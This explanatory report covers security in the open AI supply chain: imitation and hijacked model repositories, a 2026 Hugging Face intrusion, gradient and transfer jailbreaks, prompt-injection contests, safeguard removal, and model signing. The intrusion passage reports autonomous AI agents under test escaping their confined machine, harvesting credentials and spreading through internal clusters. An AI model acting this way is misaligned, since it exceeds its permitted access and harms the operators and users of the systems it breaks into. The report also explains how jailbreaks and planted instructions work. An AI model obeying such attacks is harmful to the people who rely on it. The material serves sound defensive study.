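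Waiting also delays urgent security fixes. PyPI therefore advises people to combine a cooldown with a tool that looks for known flaws, and some update tools already skip the delay for security fixes. A cooldown also works only as long as somebody scans new releases as they appear. Companies that do this found the October malware, but the March malware was found by a user whose computer crashed, which would not have happened if everyone had waited.

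### Imitations and abandoned names

An attacker without access to a trusted account can publish a convincing imitation. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face, with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on May 7, when it was already among the most popular new repositories on the site.

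The attack relied on users following instructions to download the repository and run a script, which eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord logins. It did not depend on a flaw in a model format, so saving the weights in safetensors would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions. The program also checked whether it was running in a virtual machine or under a debugger, as a researcher's copy would be, and tried to turn off some of Windows' defences.

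The page showed more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy. The displayed total is about twice PyPI's count for the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, but it is a poor measure of how many people ran the program. Attackers can fake popularity, which many users take as a sign of quality when they choose between similarly named repositories.

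Hugging Face lists models by account and model name, so a careful user could have seen that the account was not OpenAI's. That check fails when the attacker owns the correct name. If someone deletes their account and the platform lets another person register the name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. Lapsed web domains, such as those Carlini and colleagues bought, have the same weakness.

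In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks registered the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and published a replacement model containing code for remote access. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offered models from the hub by name. The researchers deployed the replacement on both services and gained access to the environments running their test deployments. They did not reach any customers, but a criminal could have used the same method against customers who deployed the model under its once genuine name. Specifying the exact version of a model would stop such a replacement, because the new owner cannot produce different files with the same fingerprint.

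Imitation best fits the claim about weak access control, because anyone can open an account, choose a plausible name and publish within minutes. Requiring proof of identity would make this harder but would also keep out many honest contributors. PyPI's figure of 700 to 800 new projects a day suggests that reviewing everything by hand would take a lot of work. Hubs could more easily protect well-known names and stop people from registering abandoned ones.

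### An uploaded dataset on Hugging Face's machines

In July 2026, an intruder used an ordinary upload to break into Hugging Face. The hub stores datasets and also processes them on its own computers, which requires reading files and settings that strangers wrote.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process datasets. The dataset exploited two weaknesses. One was a dataset loader that could run code supplied with the data, much like the trust_remote_code option for models. The other was a template injection, in which the hub treated text in a configuration file as instructions instead of plain text.

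The intruder should have been confined to that machine but gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the hub's cloud services and moved into several internal clusters, or groups of servers, over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents that worked in many thousands of small steps, using a large number of temporary environments that it soon abandoned. OpenAI models that were being tested turned out to be responsible.

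The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the hub's services used. When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It had found no sign of changes to public models, datasets or applications, and it had checked that its own published packages and container images were clean.

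An intruder who could replace official weights inside a model hub would not need anyone's password, and users would receive the altered model from the correct account. The hub can detect such a change by comparing files with fingerprints recorded earlier, which is much easier than finding a backdoor in weights of unknown origin. But the comparison works only if the intruder cannot also change the stored fingerprints.

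Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed what had happened in hours, which would normally have taken days. The agents ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after commercial models refused to process the attack commands.

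The hub found the intrusion in the week after the intruder had spread through its clusters, and did not learn of it from OpenAI, which was running the test. The hub's account of July 16 still described the model behind the agents as unknown, so OpenAI had not identified itself to the hub before the hub investigated the attack and made it public.

Afterwards, Hugging Face closed both routes that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and put stricter limits on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend helped the intruder.

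Siddiq and colleagues studied custom loading code mainly as a risk to users who run it on their own computers. The July intrusion involved the same kind of code on the hub's side, where a single upload could give an attacker access to systems that serve everyone.

Services that build software automatically face a similar problem. Many open projects run tests whenever a stranger proposes a change, and attackers have hidden commands in the title of a proposal. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid GitHub's pull_request_target setting because it is difficult to use safely. A company that accepts changes only from its own staff is less exposed, so openness to contributions does add risk in this case.

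### Credentials in open and closed companies

The claim about weak access control fits these incidents only in part. It describes the privacy-filter repository well, since Hugging Face let a stranger publish under a name that looked official. It is a poor description of LiteLLM, because in October the company had strict rules about who could release a new version. That attack succeeded because of a leaked key, a token with too many rights and an exception to the rules. At Hugging Face, an ordinary user could upload a dataset, as intended, but processing the dataset gave its author a way into the rest of the system.

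Closed companies have similar weaknesses, because they also store keys in build systems, give automated tools more access than they need and process files from customers. The domains that Hudson Rock found in the stolen archive belong largely to companies whose main products are not open source. These companies were exposed because they used the same public tools as everyone else. Anyone who installed LiteLLM on the morning of October 21, including a closed AI company, would have received the same malware.

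Paying for a closed arrangement protected some people. LiteLLM's enterprise customers, who received the software from a private registry, were unaffected in October, as were people who used LiteLLM's hosted version in March. Someone who sends text to a closed model and installs nothing avoids this type of attack almost entirely. As with malicious model files, this protection comes from hosting, not closed development.

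Openness also hurt security in one case and helped it in another. LiteLLM leaked its master key in a public repository, where anyone could read it. In a private repository, the same mistake would have exposed the key only to people who already had access. But outside companies could examine the malicious October release within six minutes because PyPI is public. Outsiders could not inspect Hugging Face's internal clusters this way, and the public learned of that intrusion because the company chose to describe it.

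Unlike most research on data poisoning and backdoors, these cases also show actual attacks, not only vulnerabilities. Criminals published malware in popular AI packages several times in one year and used some of what they stole. No one has reported that the attackers altered training data or weights, although stolen credentials could let an attacker do so, for example if they belonged to the maintainer of a popular dataset. In the case where researchers watched the attacker use stolen credentials, the attacker first checked which AI models the victims' accounts could run.

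## Adversarial inputs when the attacker has the weights

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's data, files or release process can still choose its inputs. An adversarial example exploits mistakes that a finished model already makes. Publishing the weights makes these mistakes easier to find but does not create them.

### Following the gradient

Instead of searching for the smallest change that works, an attacker can set a limit on the change and look for the one that does the most damage:

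maximise ℓ(f(x + δ, θ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here ℓ is the loss and y is the correct answer. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and ε is the most that any feature may change. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

Anyone with the weights can calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each feature i, the sign of gᵢ shows whether raising the feature increases or reduces the loss, and its size shows how strongly. If each feature changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε therefore does best by moving every feature by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ. Calculating the gradient takes about as much computation as one training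 step on a single example.

A simple model might multiply each of 1,000 features by its own weight, add up the results to get a score, and answer "yes" if the score is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the original input scores 0.8, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, so the answer becomes "no".

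Someone without the weights might raise or lower each feature by 0.1 at random. Most of the effects cancel, so the score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Flipping the answer would take a movement 25 times larger, which is practically impossible by chance. The gap is wider for bigger inputs, such as a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with about 150,000 features, because the effect of the best attack grows with the number of features, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number.

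Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient is reliable only close to the current input. Attackers therefore use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used it against two open models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama was less accurate on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the limit was higher. The attacker had the same access to both models, so the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them.

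Attacks on text need another method, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. The best-known one, GCG, uses the gradient to shortlist word fragments that might make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, then tests them on the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared a model with a version that had received extra safety training. The safety-trained version was more vulnerable to GCG than the original, however much computing the attacker used. The training helped a little, but inconsistently, against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, and it made almost no difference against ready-made prompt templates. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows that an attacker with gradients may find weaknesses that safety training has left in place or made worse.

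### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who lacks the weights can learn about the model by querying it. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that such attacks exist even for services that return only a label. In the linear example, an attacker who sees the exact score could work out every weight with 1,001 queries by changing one feature at a time. A chatbot returns text, so attackers usually revise the prompt, by hand or with another language model, and see whether the refusals weaken. Each attempt costs money, and the provider may notice the pattern and close the account. With a local copy, attackers can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and no provider can see them.

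The alternative is a transfer attack, which the attacker builds on an open model and then tries on the closed target. It works if both models make similar mistakes. Suppose the attacker in the linear example uses a stand-in model whose weights have the same signs as the target's for a share p of the features. The matching features push the target's score in the intended direction and the others push it back, so the score moves by 2p − 1. Flipping a score of 0.8 therefore requires more than 90% of the signs to match.

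Open models can endanger closed ones too. Attackers can practise on a published model with similar weaknesses, even if the target's developer has published nothing.

Measured transfer rates depend heavily on the target model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to build a piece of text that was then added to requests the targets should refuse. The text succeeded in 82% of cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, but the rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports 44% and 47% on GPT-4.1 for two versions of a newer method. On GPT-5, the stronger version reached 18.7%, while every earlier method in the comparison failed completely.

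Adversarial images transfer to other models better than adversarial text does. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the update did not make the model more resistant. These attacks slightly alter a picture so that the model interprets it as something the attacker has chosen. This is easier than getting a model to give forbidden instructions, so the rates are not comparable with those for text.

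The largest test of attack transfer between current types of model comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. The participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read while working, such as an email, a web page or a code file. An attempt usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

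None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, 25% to 64% of them worked. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks developed on a weakly defended open model therefore seem unlikely to work on a well-defended closed one. But the participants wrote these attacks by hand, without gradients, so the results do not show how well an attack optimised on Qwen's weights would transfer. Participants could also adapt a technique from one model to another, which may have inflated the rates.

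### Open-weight and closed models under the same attacks

Comparisons of open and closed models usually test jailbreaks or hijacking. In a jailbreak, the user wants an answer that the model should refuse, and any harm falls on other people. In a hijacking, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in what the user's agent reads.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has tested both. In September 2025, it compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulated environments, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn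 Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

These gaps are large, but the evaluation compared DeepSeek with four US models, one of which, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also available for download. It therefore did not cleanly compare open models with closed ones.

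CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a more favourable picture of a newer Chinese open-weight model. CAISI planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and scenario, it picked the strongest of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

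The closed models had an advantage in this test because CAISI ran them with their developers' filters on, as paying customers receive them, but ran the open-weight models on its own servers without additional filters. The comparison is realistic for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself or pay for Claude, but it doesn't separate the effect of the filters from differences between the models.

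Other tests show wide differences among both open and closed models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested open and closed models with the same set of jailbreaks. The security company F5 publishes an index of resistance to common jailbreaks and planted instructions, with results from July 2026. The rows of this table use different attacks and measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

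| Test | What it measures | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Hijacking attempts that succeeded | Kimi K2: 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | DeepSeek-V3.2: 9.6%; Llama 4 Maverick: over 30%; DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale: 45.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: over 30% |
| F5 | Resistance score (higher is safer) | Qwen3.5: 81; GLM-5.2: 47 | Claude Sonnet 5: 93 |

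The best closed models usually resist attacks better than open ones. *OpenRT* (2026) tested 20 models and found the open and closed ones about equally vulnerable overall, but the only two with average attack success below 30% were GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both closed. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), describes a test in which two closed models were roughly two to four times harder to jailbreak than four open-weight ones, with the same attacker and number of queries.

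F5 gave GLM-5.2 a low score in the same month that CAISI found it more resistant to attack than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. The two tests used different attacks and some different comparison models, so buyers should be careful about relying on any single ranking.

Keeping the weights secret is not enough to make a model robust. Researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four closed models for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), using 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok and 231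 on Gemini. Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used only fixed prompts, not attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

Open-weight models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025), attacks that disguise text with unusual characters succeeded 18.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 85.5% on Mistral 7B. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then inside eleven kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, the average rise was about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts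 than to the original ones, perhaps because they had learned to reject anything that looked like a jailbreak.

Maple and colleagues used single prompts, so the figures probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve. When Cisco tested eight open-weight models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

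### Access, training or filters

Access to the weights explains little of the gap in these comparisons, because the attackers mostly did not use them. CAISI tested jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone. Maple and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see inside the model. Gray Swan hid the models' names, so participants would not have known which weights to download.

Safety training explains more of the difference in attack success than openness does. DeepSeek-V3.2 and its Speciale variant come from the same developer and are equally open, but jailbreaks worked nearly five times as often on Speciale. Without an attack, Speciale still broke the rules in 11.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the standard version. In the Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi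 K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers hijacked the closed Gemini nearly twice as often.

Filters probably account for another part, as the set-up of the GLM-5.2 evaluation suggests. They check a model's inputs or outputs, and the provider of a closed model can apply them to every customer. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also install filters, which would protect its users from some hijacking attempts.

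These tests therefore measure little of the extra danger from an attacker who uses the weights. Tailored attacks can be much more effective than known ones. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but new attacks developed for that version, without access to its weights, succeeded much more often. Someone attacking an open-weight model could do the same work offline using the model's gradients, so the ordinary test results are best treated as a minimum estimate of the risk.

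The risk to a company using an open-weight model depends on how much the attacker knows about the deployed system. If the company runs the official weights unchanged and says so, an attacker can test inputs on an identical copy. If it fine-tunes the model privately and adds its own filters, the attacker has only an approximate copy, and inputs that fool the copy may not work on the company's system.

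### What developers cannot take back

A user who wants harmful help from a model and has its weights can remove its safeguards, rather than having to find an input that gets past them as with a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone running a model can switch off external filters, and that fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse. People have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

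Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them. A developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, check who they are or block those who break the rules.

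The harm from this loss of control depends on what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. Defenders now have roughly four to seven months to prepare before a similar ability becomes available in a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

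Developers can estimate this risk before a release by attacking their own model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields. In OpenAI's internal tests, the altered models remained less capable overall than the company's closed o3 model. On tests of biological risk, they did at most slightly better than the best existing open-weight models. Such a test can justify a release at the time, but it cannot cover better fine-tuning methods developed later, when the developer can no longer reverse the release.

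A safeguard inside the weights is more likely to last if the model never learned the dangerous material. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and in one case the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. It also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, had little effect. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Even the best of these methods only make misuse slower and more expensive, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

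All this is misuse by the person who runs the model. Removing the refusals from a private copy does not change anyone else's copy or make it easier to hijack. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to sort its email has little reason to fear that a stranger's copy will answer dangerous questions, but it should worry that the stranger might learn from that copy how to hijack the hospital's agent.

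### What defenders do with the weights

Defenders use the same gradient as attackers. In adversarial training, a developer looks for the most damaging change to each training example and then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(f(x + δ, θ), y)

The maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, with the same limit on δ, and the sum is over the training examples. The developer of a closed model can train it this way, but outside researchers need models whose weights they can obtain. *Risk Under Pressure* showed the side effect of safety training under GCG because the researchers had the weights of both versions. A customer with access only to the finished product could not have run that attack.

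Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. AISI also needs weights for some of its research on models' internal workings. Publishing weights also makes it easier to share examples of attacks. After the Gray Swan contest, the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They gave developers of closed models the attacks on their own models, and sent the full collection only to the British and American government institutes.

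Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor a model's internal signals as well as its text, because a disguised request may look harmless but still produce recognisable activity inside the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can build such a monitor itself.

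## Missing standards for origin, integrity and naming

Adversarial inputs work even on unaltered models. The other attacks, from poisoned datasets to hijacked releases, work only if a user accepts a tampered component as sound. The third claim about open development is that its components carry no common record that would let users detect tampering.

Suppose a hospital downloads a compressed copy of a language model that a stranger has fine-tuned to summarise medical notes. The hospital needs to know who made the copy, which base model and training data went into it, and whether the files have changed since. If someone later finds a backdoor in the base model, the warning also has to reach the hospital, which may never have visited the base model's page. A useful standard would let software check the copy's origin and integrity and match it to such warnings. The model's name isn't enough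 for this, because the files published under it can change.

### What a signature proves

Model signing lets users check whether files have changed. It relies on hashes, file fingerprints that some dataset maintainers also publish for their images. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint under SHA-256, a common type of hash.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works as follows:

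1. The publisher's software calculates the hash h of every file in the release, such as the weights and configuration, and lists the hashes with the file names: M = {(name₁, h(file₁)), (name₂, h(file₂)), …}.
2. It signs the list with a private key k, which gives a signature s = Sign(k, M). Only someone with k can produce s, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
3. It saves M and s in a separate file, so the model files stay as they are.
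4. The user's software checks that s is a valid signature on M and that it belongs to the publisher the user expected.
5. It calculates the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares them with M. If even one weight has changed, the comparison fails.

Publishers can also use keyless signing, as LiteLLM now does. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher receives a short-lived certificate tied to its identity, and that the signature goes into a public log, which publishers can check for signatures someone else made in their name.

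A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account approved exactly these files, but not how the files were made. Google (2025) notes that signing assumes trustworthy training infrastructure. A team that unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the poisoned model, and LiteLLM's release process signed malware in October. An imitator can also sign files, so users have to know whose signature to expect.

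A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other small files that people often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would stop the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

### Who signs and who checks

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing habits in 2023, before the OpenSSF format existed.

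| Registry | Share signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% | Mandatory |
| Docker Hub (software images) | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a dedicated tool |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% | Optional, withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% | Optional |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (saved changes to a repository) had a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Outsiders could not find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face did not publish the signers' public keys.

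Maven Central's signing mandate affected signing far more than public alarm did. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest supply-chain attacks ever, had no discernible effect. Docker Hub's tool checks each signature as it creates it, which explains why all the signatures there were valid. On the three registries without a mandate, a project that had signed once was about 40 times as likely as an average project to sign again. Setting up signing may be the main obstacle, though projects that sign may also be more careful than the rest.

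Signing is more common in open-source code generally. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits, with security-conscious and high-profile developers over-represented among the signers.

Signing the model files themselves is a newer practice, led by a few large companies. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) also names IBM and Cohere as adopters, but integration with more hubs was still on the roadmap.

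Signatures help only if somebody checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that load models onto servers must still set up this check themselves. Red Hat ships an add-on that verifies models before they start, but only in the parts of a system that an operator has labelled for it.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, which has weights rounded to fewer bits. GGUF is a popular file format for such copies. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the copy, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

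*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a converted copy of a model as Q = T(θ, r, c, m; e), where θ is the original weights, r the rounding recipe, c the calibration data that show which weights matter most, and m the tokenizer, chat template and other extras. The environment, e, includes the version of the conversion program and how it was compiled. A dishonest converter can insert a backdoor and put a valid signature on the result. To catch this, someone else has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes, which works only if they know all the inputs.

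The Debian Linux project has made over 96% of its packages reproducible in this way. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough to repeat the conversion. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but only 19 model cards named the version of the conversion program. None described the full build environment, and GGUF has no field for it.

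The failure comes more from incomplete records than from the technology. For four of the repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files of the most common 4-bit type. After the researchers supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files were bit-for-bit identical on ordinary PC processors. The name of the compression type, "Q4_K_M", had not fully specified the recipe. The researchers also found a compiler setting that made all the tested machines produce identical files, with negligible loss of quality.

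Repeating a conversion shows only that the converter was honest. If the original weights already contain a backdoor, an honest conversion reproduces it.

Every new version of a model also needs its own signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning, compression and pruning each require new hashes, and that hashing a model of a terabyte or more on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage.

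### Component lists and model cards

Recording a model's origin takes more than a signature. In a model card, the publisher describes the model's purpose, training data, tests and limitations for human readers. A component list, or AI bill of materials, puts similar information into fields that software can read. Both usually rely on unverified claims by the publisher. The description in the malicious privacy-filter repository was copied from OpenAI's, and a component list made from that page would have repeated the false information.

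SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few people use them, partly because easy-to-use tools are scarce and the two formats are not fully compatible. The formats are also unfinished. SPDX's fields for fine-tuning history were still a proposal in September 2025, according to references in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025).

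In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much a component list made today could contain. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. About 73% included a licence and 39% named any datasets. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful.

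Twenty of the 100 points are for basics such as a serial number and a format version, which every list had, so the average score makes the publishers' documentation look more complete than it is. However, several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 lists. The generator probably failed to find some information that was on the model cards, which may have made the score unfairly low.

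*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted only the hub's own tags, across 1.92 million models. Publishers had named a base model for 29.6% of the models and training datasets for 7.1%. The dataset figure is much lower than Erfan and colleagues' 39%, probably because most of these models are obscure and their publishers documented them less. Some of the models without a named base model have none to name.

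Recording the inputs during training is more reliable. The AIBoMGen tool hashes the datasets, notes the software environment and signs the resulting list. An outsider can then confirm which files the model was trained on, although those files may still be poisoned.

### Flagged models in other people's code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied whether warnings reach the developers who use a model. They searched public GitHub code for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They also traced the models through Hugging Face's records of fine-tuned derivatives and hosted applications.

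A "flagged" model is one that a scanner's rule classes as unsafe, for example because it includes a pickle file, but it has not necessarily been proved malicious. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
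| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The most widely used flagged model, apart from test models, classifies the sentiment of text in several languages. It had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Of its 24 derivatives, only four had switched to safetensors. The scanner flagged code that could run from the pickle file, but Nguyen and colleagues do not describe what the file does.

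These numbers measure exposure, because a program that contains a model's name may never load that model. The search also missed names that programs assemble while running.

The researchers then looked at how developers use the models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They left out test files, converted the rest into graphs of how data flows through the program, and searched for structures that recur around a flagged model's name. Some developers pass the name straight to a loading function. Others route it through variables or helper functions, or load the model only under certain practical conditions, such as when no copy is already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. A search for frequent patterns could miss a few careful projects, but developers clearly don't make these checks routinely.

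Nguyen and colleagues also found 554 places where the way the code loaded a model was relevant to a specific warning. In 553 of them, the code lacked a safeguard or switched it off. This count may overstate the number of unsafe programs, because it includes code that leaves the weights-only setting unspecified, even though newer versions of PyTorch turn that setting on by default.

Python developers have lock files and pip-audit, a tool that compares their installed packages with a list of known flaws. Models have no equally mature equivalent. Developers have to specify the exact version of a Hugging Face model by hand. If a model has been flagged, the warning appears only on its Hugging Face page and not when the model is loaded, so someone who copied the code from another project won't see it. Most derivatives had no warning even on their pages, since the scanner had flagged only 43 of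 the 419, and many had probably never been scanned.

Nguyen and colleagues propose showing warnings in the hub's download function, which many libraries share. They also propose publishing machine-readable flaw records, which software could pass on to derivatives. Google suggests that signed records could automate much of the response to an attack. For example, if the records named the training data, a search could find every model trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

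### What closed developers disclose

Usable formats exist for signatures and component lists, but most publishers don't use them. The field has no common way, however, to carry warnings from a model to everything built on it.

Closed developers publish even less about where their models come from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their flagship models. The average score was about 41, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five companies with open weights outscored the eight closed ones in every area.

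The averages that Wan and colleagues give imply about 50 points for the open group and 35 for the closed one. IBM's score of 95 accounts for much of that lead, and without it the open average drops to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, average 30, so developers that publish weights often disclose little about their data.

The index measures what the public can learn. A closed developer may keep excellent internal records, but its customers have no hash to compare, so they cannot confirm that the model they are using today is the one they tested last month. A closed developer that builds on public datasets and models starts with the same incomplete records as everyone else.

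### Whether a shared standard creates a shared target

A common format or library could also help attackers, because one flaw would expose everyone who relies on it. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects using Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other libraries often end up calling the same Hugging Face download functions. They also describe an attack on Ultralytics' YOLO software in which malicious code in the download and model files ran a cryptocurrency miner before the model loaded.

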